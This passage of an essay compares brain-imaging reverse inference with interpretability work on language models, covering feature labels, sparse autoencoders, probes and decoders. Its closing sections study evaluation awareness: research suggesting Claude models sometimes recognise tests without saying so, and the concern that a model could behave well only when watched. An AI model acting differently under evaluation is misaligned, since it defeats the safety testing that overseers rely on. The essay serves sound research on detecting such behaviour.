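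If 3,000 formulas were tested and none activated the feature, the limit would fall to 0.1% and precision would be at least 75%, provided no other inputs activate the feature. A language model could easily generate that many formulas. Producing 3,000 cases in which a model really deceives a user is much harder, which is one reason rare states are difficult to detect.

Tests often exclude rare features as well as rare inputs, as the sensitivity test by Tian and colleagues did. Some concepts have no feature. O'Neill and colleagues point out that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest autoencoder that Templeton's team trained on it had features for only about 60% of them. The model may therefore represent a rare concept even if no feature is active for it.

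### Results that a reader can recompute

Researchers cannot test a label on every collection of text, but they can report results that let others estimate how well it will work on their own text. An $F_1$ score is not enough, because many combinations of precision and recall produce the same score.

Precision is more useful if the report also gives $\pi$, the base rate of inputs that fit the label. The odds that an activation fits are the Bayes factor times the base-rate odds. If the Bayes factor stays the same, a reader whose text has a base rate of $\pi'$ can convert the reported precision $p$ to a new precision $p'$:

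$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

For the legal feature, the library would report a precision of 99.6% and a base rate of 5%. With a base rate of 0.01%, the software company would calculate a precision of 30%. The true figure is 1.1%. The calculation is wrong because comments are 40 times as common at the company as at the library, which changes the Bayes factor.

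To get the right answer, the company needs the activation rate for each kind of input. If $r_k$ is the rate for kind $k$ and $q_k$ is its share of the reader's own text, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{k \text{ fits}} q_k r_k}{\sum_{k} q_k r_k}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{k \text{ fits}} q_k r_k}{\sum_{k \text{ fits}} q_k}$$

If a label covers several kinds of input that activate the feature at different rates, recall depends on the proportion of each kind. With Karne's figures for the deepest layer, recall would be about 90% if nine in ten of the relevant sentences were in English and the rest in Serbian Cyrillic, but 65% if all were in Serbian Cyrillic.

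A useful report on the legal feature could therefore be a short table of counts:

| Kind of input | Number tested | Number active |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations | 1,000 | 900 |
| Code comments | 1,000 | 20 |
| Chemical formulas | 10 | 0 |
| Other text | 10,000 | 0 |

The counts should be repeated for each activation threshold that someone might use to trigger an alarm. The inputs in each row should be similar enough for the row's rate to hold elsewhere, so if Python comments activate the feature more often than Java comments, they need separate rows. With this table, the library and the software company can each calculate their own precision, and the chemical company can see that ten formulas are too few to justify relying on the label.

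## When the list of functions or the units are wrong

Counting activations for each kind of input sometimes shows that a component responds to several kinds that no familiar word covers. Suppose a network feature labelled "deception" is active on lies, poker bluffs and warnings about scams. There are three possible explanations:

- The feature has several functions, and activity in the rest of the network determines which one it performs.
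- It has one function that we have no word for, such as responding to any gap between what a speaker says and what the speaker believes.
- It is a mixture of separate units, one each for lies, bluffs and scams.

Each explanation requires a different change to Poldrack's schema, in which activity in area Z is evidence of process X. If the component has several functions, researchers should limit the inference to a particular context. If it has one unnamed function, they should replace process X. If it is a mixture, they should replace area Z.

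The activations that raised the problem fit all three explanations, so researchers need further evidence:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Several functions | The component's role changes with the other components that are active, and no single description predicts its activity |
| One unnamed function | A description that researchers write in advance predicts which new inputs will activate the component |
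| A mixture of units | Dividing the component gives parts that are each more selective on new data |

Sarcasm would be a good test for the "deception" feature. Someone who says "lovely weather" in a storm does not believe it, but is not deceiving anyone. A feature that responds to gaps between words and beliefs should be active on the remark, but there is no reason to expect this if the feature is described only by a list of lies, bluffs and scams.

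### A more abstract label for a brain region

The left posterior lateral fusiform gyrus is more active when people look at words than when they look at checkerboards. In 2000 Laurent Cohen and colleagues concluded that this region identifies the visual forms of words. As Klein recounts, Cathy Price and Karl Friston objected in 2005 that it also shows greater activity in many other contrasts. For example, it is more active when people name a pictured object than when they read its name, and when they read braille words than when they read braille nonwords. Naming patches of colour also activates it.

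Price and Friston thought the list of functions was wrong. They proposed giving each region a label general enough to explain all its activity, and suggested "sensorimotor integration", the combining of perception with action, for this region. If every task that activates the region involves sensorimotor integration, then activity there implies it with certainty, and the reverse inference is valid. They would also drop the region's word-form label, because they think word recognition arises from interactions between regions.

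Klein illustrates this idea with a computer subroutine that converts signals into their component frequencies. The same abstract description applies whether an image program uses the subroutine to find detail it can discard or an audio program uses it to separate channels.

But Klein objects that, at some level of abstraction, nearly all of the cortex does sensorimotor integration. The label cannot explain why reading activates this region and not another, and hardly any theory of reading would conflict with it. Invented figures show the cost. Suppose the region is active in 30% of all tasks, including 80% of those that involve reading words:

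| Candidate function | Share of tasks that involve it | Probability of it after activity |
|---|---|---|
| Reading words | 5% | 13% |
| A function of intermediate generality | 35% | 95% |
| Sensorimotor integration | 95% | 100% |

Observing activity makes it certain that sensorimotor integration occurred, but this was already 95% probable before the scan. The intermediate function would be much more useful, and Price and Friston's proposal depends on finding a function like it.

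Klein doubts that one informative description can always cover all of a part's functions. The pistons in many diesel trucks normally transmit power from burning fuel, but when the engine brake is on, they compress air to slow the truck. Klein argues that any description covering both jobs would be true of everything under the bonnet. This goes too far, because "compresses the gas in its cylinder" covers both jobs and is not true of the radiator. But someone who knows only that a piston is compressing gas cannot tell whether it is powering the truck or slowing it. An abstract label can therefore correctly describe what a part does in general (role inference) but be little help in working out what it is doing at a given moment (state inference).

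The insula may have the same problem. Poldrack and Yarkoni describe a Neurosynth analysis in which nearly every kind of task activated the anterior insula, but the association was strongest for processes such as task switching and response inhibition. They suggest that the region may have a basic role in goal-directed processes that all complex thinking requires. If so, insula activity in people listening to a ringing iPhone would be very weak evidence of how they feel about the phone.

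### Neural reuse and context

The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson accepts that regions have many functions. According to his theory of neural reuse, the brain acquires new abilities mainly by combining existing circuits in new ways, rather than dedicating a circuit to each ability. Much of the evidence comes from different tasks that activate the same regions, such as naming pictures, reading braille and judging whether words rhyme. Poldrack and Yarkoni also list studies linking the anterior insula to pain, noticing errors, sustained attention and the sounds of speech.

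Overlapping responses on a standard brain map are weak evidence that the same tissue serves several functions. Language and mental effort both activate Broca's area, but Fedorenko and colleagues looked at individual people and found that the two responses came from separate areas side by side. To support the claim that tissue is shared, researchers would need to find both responses in the same small piece of tissue in the same person.

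*Distinct neural specializations for learning to read words and name objects* points out that people have been literate too recently for a brain region to have evolved for reading. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues therefore proposed that neurons in the left fusiform gyrus that serve object perception become specialised for written words through practice. They found that under some conditions the area responds more strongly to words than to visually matched drawings of objects. If they are right, experience can give a circuit a new use. But the circuit may perform the same operation on letters that it once performed on other shapes, so we cannot tell from reading whether the region has several functions or one that we have not named.

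Klein proposes keeping specific labels and attaching a context to each. If a region performs function F in context C, and it is active in a task that belongs to C, then it is performing F in that task. This resembles Hutzler's proposal to count only similar tasks, but Klein defines context as the network of regions at work, which the task indicates only roughly.

Researchers may disagree about which tasks share a context. One group found that part of the fusiform gyrus was more active for faces than for houses and inferred a specialised module for faces. Another group examined the same contrast and inferred that a single recognition process handles both faces and houses, which place different demands on it. Klein thinks the groups disagree about what people are doing when they look at a face, which the difference in activity cannot settle.

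Appealing to context could also make an account of a region's function impossible to disprove, if researchers can assign the region a new context whenever it is unexpectedly active. To avoid this, they would need to identify the context independently, by measuring which other regions are active, and then show that the region's function changes with it. Anderson warns that networks, like individual regions, may have several functions.

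### Testing the list of mental processes

Another obstacle is that psychologists disagree about what the processes in their cognitive ontology are. Poldrack and Yarkoni quote four published definitions of working memory. One defines it as actively maintaining a limited amount of information, and another as a system that provides access to whatever information current thinking requires. A region could be selective for working memory under one definition but not the other.

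Poldrack and colleagues created the Cognitive Atlas, an open database, to make such disagreements explicit. It separates concepts, such as the phonological loop (a short-term store for speech sounds), from the tasks used to measure them. It also links each concept to a contrast within a task, not to the whole task. For example, the phonological loop might be measured by comparing memory for similar-sounding and different-sounding items. Two researchers who disagree about working memory could each list the contrasts they think measure it, and might discover they were using one name for two things.

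The Atlas records claims about processes but does not show which are correct. In a 2010 study that Klein describes, Agatha Lenartowicz and colleagues tried to test some of these claims. They took four supposed parts of cognitive control: selecting a response, inhibiting a response, switching tasks and working memory. They collected BrainMap contrasts meant to isolate each one, and trained a classifier to tell them apart by their activation patterns. It could distinguish most of the processes from one another, and easily distinguished all four from bilingual language tasks. But it did much worse with task switching, which Klein sees as a possible reason to remove that concept from the list.

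The result could also arise if experimenters study task switching with tasks that require working memory, which would make the patterns similar even if the processes are distinct. The choice of tasks could also make a process look more distinct than it is. For example, if most studies of inhibition ask people to withhold a button press, a classifier could recognise those studies by their hand movements. Using several tasks for each process, and testing the classifier on a task it was not trained on, would help to rule out both errors.

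Even a real failure to separate two processes would not settle whether to drop one. Poldrack and Yarkoni know of no general rule for deciding when a psychological concept is no longer useful. Replacing "working memory" with a long list of mechanisms might match the brain better but be too unwieldy to use. They would still give weight to biology. They would probably prefer a model with eight parameters that explained 93% of the variation in behaviour to a model with one parameter that explained 92%, if each of the eight matched a known biological variable and the single parameter did not.

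### How two units can hold three features

Neural networks have polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated kinds of input. One cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts' directions overlap slightly (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024, *A is for Absorption*).

Suppose a model has only two units but needs features for recipes, chess and poetry. It can give them three directions, 120 degrees apart:

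$$d_{\text{recipes}} = (0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_{\text{chess}} = (0.5,\ -0.87), \qquad d_{\text{poetry}} = (-1,\ 0)$$

The numbers in each pair are the activity of unit 1 and unit 2 when only that feature is active. Unit 1 is at 0.5 for both recipes and chess, so its activity alone is not evidence for one over the other. A researcher who read the passages that most activate unit 1 might mistakenly look for something that recipes and chess share, such as following rules, when the model need not represent any such concept.

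To recover a feature from the pair of activities $h$, the model can calculate

$$r_i = \max(0,\; d_i \cdot h)$$

For a recipe, this gives a reading of 1 for recipes and 0 for chess and poetry, whose values of −0.5 are set to zero. If recipes and chess are both active, $h$ is (1, 0) and the readings for both are 0.5. If all three features are active, they cancel out and every reading is 0.

Superposition works best when features are rarely active together. If two features are each independently active on 1% of inputs, only 1% of the inputs that activate one will also activate the other.

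An ideal sparse autoencoder would replace the two units with three features, one for each direction. This changes the units, but we would still describe them with our existing concepts, because people or language models write the labels in ordinary words. If the model used a category with no English name, the autoencoder might give it its own feature, but the label would be the closest English phrase.

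### Features that split, combine or absorb one another

Researchers have to choose how many features an autoencoder will have, and different sizes produce different units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into three in a larger autoencoder. Splitting can be harmless if the parts are easy to find. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) warns that a "punctuation" feature may split into features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general, even if the model uses that general category.

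Larger dictionaries can also combine features. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a small dictionary has three features for colours and three for shapes, so a blue square activates two features. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, so a blue square activates only one. Training rewards activating fewer features, which favours the nine combinations over the six simpler features.

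Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in a real model by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Features in larger dictionaries were often combinations like this rather than basic units, but some added information that smaller dictionaries had missed. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, because they doubt that larger dictionaries will eventually produce one correct list.

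Absorption, as when an "algebra" feature leaves a "maths" feature inactive, is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated it with artificial data. A general feature was active on 25% of inputs. A more specific one was active on 5%, and only when the general feature was active too. Suppose both have a strength of 1 and are at right angles. If the autoencoder keeps them separate, it uses total activity of 1 on 20% of inputs and 2 on 5%, which gives an average penalty of

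$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.30$$

It can instead use a single feature that points halfway between the two directions whenever both are present. That feature needs an activity of only $\sqrt{2}$, so the average falls to

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.27$$

The reconstruction is perfect either way, so training favours the arrangement with the lower total loss. The feature for the general concept is then active on only 20 of every 25 inputs that contain the concept, a recall of 80%.

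Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One feature seemed to respond to words that start with "S", but it was inactive on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead and carried the first-letter information. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries.

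A "deception" feature could likewise fail to activate on phishing emails if the dictionary also had a "phishing" feature. Relabelling it "deception except in phishing emails" would not help much, because that label describes how the autoencoder divides concepts among its features, not a distinction the model makes. Some newer methods try to fix the problem by changing the autoencoder's training. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty for spreading one concept across several features, and *Tree SAE* (2026) learns features in a hierarchy.

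### Different features from different training runs

Two training runs can produce different units even with the same data and dictionary size. Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of features reappeared when one large autoencoder was retrained, compared with 42% for a smaller one for the model Pythia 160M. Across nine runs of the smaller autoencoder, about 35% of features appeared in only one run.

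Some of these unmatched features had high-scoring labels. The label for a feature for words common in formal and legal language scored 0.91 out of 1, but the closest match the procedure found in another run was a feature for punctuation and short connecting words. A high label score is therefore not evidence that another run would find the same feature.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in another run about 75% of the time. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Paulo and Belrose used different models and required a match on both of the directions that define a feature, instead of one, so their figures are not directly comparable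 with this one.

Removing a set of stable features also damaged the autoencoder's reconstruction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The labels of stable features described phrases and broader meanings more often, and fragments of words less often, than the labels of unstable features did.

The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they covered much the same part of the activation space in each run, just as two grids laid at different angles can cover the same field. In such cases, the group may be a better unit than any single feature in it.

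Whether two features match also depends on whether researchers compare their directions or their activity. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, proved that two features can have the same direction but never be active together, or have unrelated directions but always be active together in the same proportion. The pattern of activity matters more for reverse inference, which starts from activity. Researchers can safely apply a label from one run to a feature from another only if both features are active on the same inputs.

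### Grouping features into parcels

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, built larger units out of features. They recorded how strongly features responded to datasets covering many abilities, and grouped features with similar responses into "parcels", a term from brain mapping. For Gemma 2 2B, they tried up to 300 parcels and chose 270, with labels such as "contradiction analysis" and "key-concept retrieval".

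The texts that most activated a parcel were more similar to one another (0.638 on average) than to the texts that most activated other parcels (0.433). Some similarity is expected, because Sun and colleagues had grouped the features by their responses to the same kinds of material. Their tests on new data are more convincing. Descriptions of parcels were better than descriptions of random groups at predicting which held-out examples would activate the features they described. Matched parcels in different models also had more similar activity and functions than random parcels, and changing a parcel's activity tended to change the output in the way its label implied.

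These results suggest that parcels capture something real about the models, but not that there are exactly 270 functions. Sun and colleagues chose that number partly because it gave good descriptions with little repetition, so the available vocabulary influenced the units. The datasets also influenced them. If no dataset separates lying from bluffing, features for the two will respond similarly and may end up in one parcel. Lenartowicz and colleagues had a similar problem because they could test only distinctions that experimenters had already built into their tasks.

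Parcels could help with unstable features if different training runs divide the same activity among different features but produce the same parcels. Researchers could test this directly by training several autoencoders on one model, building parcels from each, and comparing them. But larger units lose detail, and a parcel that combines lies with fiction would be a poor monitor for deception even if it appeared in every run.

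### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, want to change the concepts instead. They argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, so familiar words will often misdescribe what a model represents. Their example is a neuron that OpenAI researchers named the "sentiment neuron" because its activity correlated with whether a text was positive or negative. This name encourages people to assume that the neuron's concept of sentiment matches the human one. A new word would remind people that the two concepts probably differ in ways no one has discovered yet.

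Hewitt and colleagues partly agree with the objection that a long enough combination of existing words can already describe any concept, but they reply that long descriptions are hard to reuse and combine. The word "house", for example, makes it easy to form "houseboat" and "courthouse". They also point to research in which four top chess grandmasters learned new concepts taken from the chess program AlphaZero, so at least some machine concepts are unfamiliar but learnable.

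Hewitt and colleagues create a new word by adding it to a language model's vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent it. In one experiment, they had the model Gemma score its own answers and trained a word to mean "good" according to those scores. Gemma gave answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5 when the prompt asked for "extremely" good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when it asked for "extremely not" good ones. The difference is modest, but the second set of answers included refusals, which hints that Gemma scores refusals low.

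In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven properties, such as flattery and short answers. On average, using the new word moved Gemma's behaviour 92% of the way from its usual level to the level in the training examples. When the researchers replaced each word in the prompt with Gemma's own description of it, behaviour still moved 83% of the way.

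The descriptions did not always mean what the researchers intended. Gemma described a word trained on incorrect answers as meaning incomplete or incoherent answers, yet that description made its answers even more incorrect than the training examples. For a word trained on single-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym. Few people would understand a request for "a lack answer", but it cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8.

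These experiments show that a model can learn a word from examples and may use it in ways that surprise us. They are less useful for naming components. The researchers chose all seven properties, so the high success rate is mostly evidence that models can learn our concepts. Each word is also tied to a kind of output rather than to a feature or neuron. To use such a word in a reverse inference, researchers would have to show that some component is active when the word applies and inactive when it does not.

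### What new units and new concepts would need to show

Changing the units or the list of functions can make selectivity look better than it is. For almost any label, a large enough dictionary will contain a feature that matches it by chance, and a vague enough concept will fit almost any component.

New units should be more selective than the old ones on inputs that researchers did not use to find them. They should also do better than an equal number of random groupings. Other training runs should produce the same units, or at least the same groups. The division of Broca's area into language and effort areas meets a similar standard, because it reappeared in nearly everyone Fedorenko and colleagues scanned.

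People who have learned a new concept should be able to agree on which unfamiliar inputs fit it, and those inputs should activate the component. The concept must also exclude enough inputs for the component's activity to be informative, which "sensorimotor integration" may not do, and it needs a use beyond the component that inspired it. If a new word means only "whatever activates feature 1085", someone who applies it to an input is reporting only that feature 1085 is active.

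For the "deception" feature, it makes sense to check the unit before changing the concept, because a new label for a feature that mixes several concepts would leave them mixed. Researchers could train several larger dictionaries and see whether lies, bluffs and scam warnings consistently activate different features. If one feature still responds to all three and also to sarcasm, they could try relabelling it as a gap between words and beliefs. But a larger dictionary can also split a feature that the model uses as a single unit, as in the punctuation example. To find out whether the model treats lies, bluffs and scam warnings alike, researchers would need to change the features' activity and observe the effect on the output.

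## Reading the current process from activity: decoders, probes and labelled features

Poldrack suggested inferring which process is going on in a brain from several regions together rather than from one, but counting how often each combination of regions is active would take far more scans than the databases hold. A pattern classifier, or decoder, avoids this counting. It gives each voxel a weight, adds up the weighted activity, and uses the total to choose between processes. Researchers who study language models use the same method and call it probing.

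### How a decoder works

Suppose a brain region has two voxels. When people look at faces, the first voxel has an activity of 3 and the second an activity of 1. When they look at houses, the two values swap. The region's average activity is 2 either way, so it gives no evidence of which one people are looking at. Subtracting the second voxel's activity from the first's gives 2 for faces and −2 for houses, which separates the two.

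A linear classifier finds such weights automatically. If $x$ is the list of voxel activities in a scan, it calculates

$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

and answers "faces" if $s$ is positive and "houses" if $s$ is negative. Here $w$ contains one weight per voxel and $b$ is a constant. With more than two tasks, the classifier can calculate a score for each task and choose the highest.

Researchers typically build and test a decoder in four steps:

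1. They scan people doing known tasks and label each scan with its task.
2. They set aside the scans of some of the people.
3. A program adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the classifier sorts the remaining scans as well as it can.
4. They freeze the weights and count how often the classifier names the right task for the people they set aside.

Testing on new people is essential. A scan has many more voxels than a study has participants, so some set of weights will almost always fit the training scans perfectly, even if the labels are random.

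Weiskopf's *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind* describes an early success in decoding. Kamitani and Tong trained a classifier on activity in the visual cortex while people looked at stripes tilted one way or the other. They then showed both sets of stripes at once and asked people to attend to one set. The classifier identified the attended set nearly 80% of the time, although the picture was the same whichever set people attended to.

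### Decoding tasks and decoding processes

*Decoding the Large-Scale Structure of Brain Function* (Poldrack, Halchenko and Hanson, 2009) applied the method to the whole brain, using scans of 130 people from eight studies. The tasks included judging rhymes and holding items in memory. For people it had not been trained on, the classifier identified the task correctly 80% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing.

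That is much stronger evidence than activity in Broca's area provides. If the eight tasks were equally common and errors fell evenly on the seven wrong answers, an answer of "rhyming" would have a Bayes factor of

$$\frac{0.80}{0.20/7} = 28$$

compared with 2.3 for Broca's area and language. Slides from the Poldrack Lab describe a larger test with 26 tasks and 338 people, in which accuracy fell to 47%. The activity was not much weaker as evidence, though. Under the same assumptions, the Bayes factor would be about 22. Accuracy fell mostly because the classifier had more wrong answers to choose from.

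But a classifier can identify a task without identifying the mental processes involved. In the 2009 experiment, the training scans came from the same eight studies as the test scans. *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* points out that the classifier may therefore have detected the studies' protocols instead of the mental processes. The same doubt applies to the classifier that Lenartowicz and colleagues trained to distinguish between parts of cognitive control.

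Researchers can exclude this explanation only by testing the decoder on studies that were not used to train it. Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues did this in *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (2018), using almost 7,000 activation maps from 837 people, covering 196 experimental conditions in 30 studies. They described each condition with several terms, such as "visual", "faces" and "right hand", and trained a decoder to predict whether each term applied. In each of 100 rounds, they trained it on 27 studies and tested it on the other three.

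Their decoder has two layers. The first contains many simple classifiers, some of which compare closely related terms, such as faces with places or the left hand with the right. The second combines their scores into a decision about each term. The comparisons between related terms prevent a common error. Because few of the other examples involve hands, a classifier trained to separate right-hand responses from everything else would mostly learn to detect hand movements and mistake the left hand for the right.

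Varoquaux and colleagues scored their decoder by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, the measure Bykov and colleagues used to score labels for neurons. Here it is the probability that a random scan with a term gets a higher score than a random scan without it. They did not use the percentage of correct answers because many terms were rare, so a decoder that never predicted "left foot" would be right about nearly every scan. The decoder outperformed two standard classifiers and Neurosynth, and it could identify even some fairly rare terms in new studies, but it did poorly at identifying when people were looking at digits. It was also more accurate on new people from studies used in training than on new studies, so part of what a decoder learns is specific to the study.

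Most of the terms in this experiment describe what people saw, heard or did. Hidden processes are harder to decode, because researchers first have to agree on which tasks involve them. The decoder associated calculation with part of the cerebellum that earlier work had linked to working memory. Mental arithmetic relies on working memory, but working memory was not on the list of terms, so "calculation" was the closest label available. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* used a much longer list of mental concepts and tens of thousands of images, and tested its decoder on new studies too. Its labels came from the descriptions that accompanied the images, so if the researchers who wrote them were wrong about what a task involved, the decoder would learn their mistake.

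### A reliable sign or the process itself

Weiskopf distinguishes two conclusions one might draw from a successful decoder. In predictive reverse inference, activity is a reliable sign that a process is going on. In functional reverse inference, the activity also realizes the process, meaning that its function is to carry out the process. Suppose activity $N_1$ realizes a process and always causes activity $N_2$ elsewhere. Both are equally good signs of the process, but only $N_1$ explains it. Doctors use many signs like $N_2$, such as a blood protein that rises with a disease without causing it.

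In *What Decoding Can’t Do*, Weiskopf argues that decoding supports predictive inferences but is not enough for functional ones, partly because classifiers use any information that improves their answers. He mentions a study that decoded reinforcement (whether an outcome was rewarding) from 30% of all voxels, in nearly every major division of the brain. Probably not all of these voxels have the function of processing reinforcement.

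Large weights do not identify the important regions either. Suppose region 1 has a signal $s$ that is 1 during pain and 0 otherwise, while head movement adds noise of $2n$. Region 2 does not respond to pain at all, but movement adds noise of $n$:

$$x_1 = s + 2n, \qquad x_2 = n, \qquad x_1 - 2x_2 = s$$

The best classifier gives region 2 twice as much weight as region 1, because it uses region 2 to cancel the noise. Someone who looked for the "pain region" on a map of the weights would wrongly choose region 2. Weiskopf cites a similar example by Haufe and colleagues.

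Varoquaux and colleagues anticipated this problem and kept only voxels that were both useful to the decoder and more active in conditions with the term than in related conditions without it. This rule would exclude region 2 but not $N_2$ in Weiskopf's example, which is active whenever the process occurs and predicts it perfectly.

Weiskopf also argues that the weights can be unstable. One study he cites changed a setting that controls how simple the weights must be. The correlation between weight maps from separate training runs rose from 0 to 0.5, but accuracy fell from about 72% to 50%. The most accurate classifier therefore gave the least consistent maps of which voxels mattered. Finally, classifiers do not show the direction of causation. When a classifier identifies a picture from the brain activity of people who saw it, the inference goes from effect to cause.

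Some defenders of decoding would accept much of this. Del Pinal and Nathan argue that decoding avoids the usual problem with reverse inference because researchers compare patterns within one experiment, without assuming that each region has a known function. They want to know which processes a task engages, not how the brain implements them. Varoquaux and Poldrack go further and argue that models that predict behaviour from neural activity can support robust reverse inference and extend theories beyond single experiments.

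The distinction matters more for role inference than for state inference. Researchers need only a reliable sign of process X to conclude that a task engages it, as in Poldrack's schema, but they need a functional inference to conclude that a region's role is to carry out X. A predictive inference still requires the right label for what the decoder has detected. If people answer one task with the left hand and another with the right, a decoder can tell the tasks apart perfectly even if the thinking is identical. Weiskopf therefore rejects the principle that two tasks must involve different cognitive processes if a decoder can distinguish them.

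An experiment by Knops and colleagues shows how uncertain the label can be. They trained a classifier to tell left from right eye movements using parietal activity, with about 70% accuracy, and then applied it to people doing arithmetic. It labelled 61% of additions and 51% of subtractions "right". They concluded that eye movements and arithmetic share computations in this region. A "right" label has a Bayes factor of only 0.61/0.51, or 1.2, as evidence that someone is adding rather than subtracting. If the region does take part in both eye movements and arithmetic, its activity again fits more than one process.

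### Linear probes

A linear probe is a decoder for an artificial network. Researchers run many labelled inputs through the network, record its activations at a chosen layer and token, and train a classifier on them. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, write their probe as

$$\hat{y} = W^{\top} x + b$$

where $x$ is the list of activations and $\hat{y}$ contains one score for each of 13 emotions. Their inputs were short descriptions of events, labelled with the emotion that the person involved had reported. They trained separate probes for each layer of several models. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers, accuracy at the last token rose until layer 10 and then barely changed.

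These probes identify an emotion in a story, but this does not show that the model has that emotion, just as a feature that responds to stories about liars does not show that the model is lying. Tak and colleagues also kept only the stories for which the model's answer matched the human label, so a probe's accuracy at the last token cannot show whether it detects the emotion in the story or the word the model is about to produce. They then moved activations from one story to another and observed the effect on the answer, which is better evidence of what the activations do.

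Information that a probe can decode may have no effect on the output. Suppose a layer has two units, one for a message's topic and one for whether it contains a date, and the next layer receives input only from the topic unit. A probe could detect dates perfectly, but changing the date unit would not change the reply. Hu and colleagues cite work on language models that encoded grammatical properties their task did not require, and other work in which a probe's accuracy did not track how much a property mattered to the model's behaviour. They describe a similar result in people. Researchers could decode an object's category from much of the visual system, but activity in only some of those areas predicted how people categorised it.

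A decoder's failure is weak evidence that information is absent. Decoders using recordings from single neurons in monkeys' visual cortex can identify faces that decoders using fMRI cannot, probably because neurons with similar responses are not close enough together for a voxel's signal to reflect those responses. A linear probe can likewise miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form.

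Whether a model uses the information it encodes can be crucial for a safety team. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", and that awareness of being tested had only modest effects on behaviour. The first result alone would not establish such awareness. Tests differ from real conversations in topic, format and length, so a probe could separate them even in a model with no concept of a test.

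### Does the model suspect a test?

AI companies want to detect this awareness because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would pass its safety evaluations but could still behave badly in use. The simplest method is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model might suspect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that an analysis of internal activity was run on transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests and, in about 29% of them, found signs that the model considered that it might be in a test.

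*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two language models together. The first receives a list of activations from a single token and writes a few paragraphs about it. The second tries to reconstruct the activations from those paragraphs. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations. The method writes a new label for each list of activations instead of using a fixed list of labelled features.

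To look for awareness of testing in Claude Opus 4.6, they chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated an explanation for each token, and had another language model judge whether any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. One such explanation is enough to flag a transcript. The main results, including some from Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a summary of the work, were:

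| Transcripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability | 26% |
| A test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Conversations on Claude.ai that users had shared for training | Under 1% |

In the destructive coding test, the model never wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Ten of the 16 evaluations had rates above 5%, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

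False positives are a serious concern because a single token is enough to flag a transcript. If the explanations were independent and 1% of them referred to a test by mistake, about 40% of transcripts would be flagged in error. The low rates in real use show that such mistakes are much rarer. But the Claude Code rate is based on only 50 transcripts, 2 of which were flagged, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Evaluations with rates only slightly above 5% may therefore not differ from ordinary programming sessions.

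Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is in a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their measure indirectly. Two people graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic judge 97% of the time. This shows that the judge interprets the explanations correctly, but the explanations could still misdescribe the activations. They usually get the general theme of the text right, but often include false details, such as invented quotations from it.

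They then varied things that should affect the model's suspicion. The measure was higher on evaluations than in real use. It rose in six evaluations when they steered the model's activations towards awareness of testing, and fell when they steered the other way. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, for instance by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a casual request from someone in a lab. The measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several differences were too small to be conclusive.

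These checks are good evidence that the measure tracks something about tests, but weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested. The judge counted an explanation as a sign of awareness if it mentioned a "GPQA-style question", after a well-known science test, but a model could recognise the style of a question without concluding that anyone is testing it now. The two flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. All three checks would give the same results if the explanations reflected test-like content instead of a belief about the situation. Trying the measure on real conversations that discuss tests at length, and on tests without any of the usual signs, would help to separate the two possibilities.

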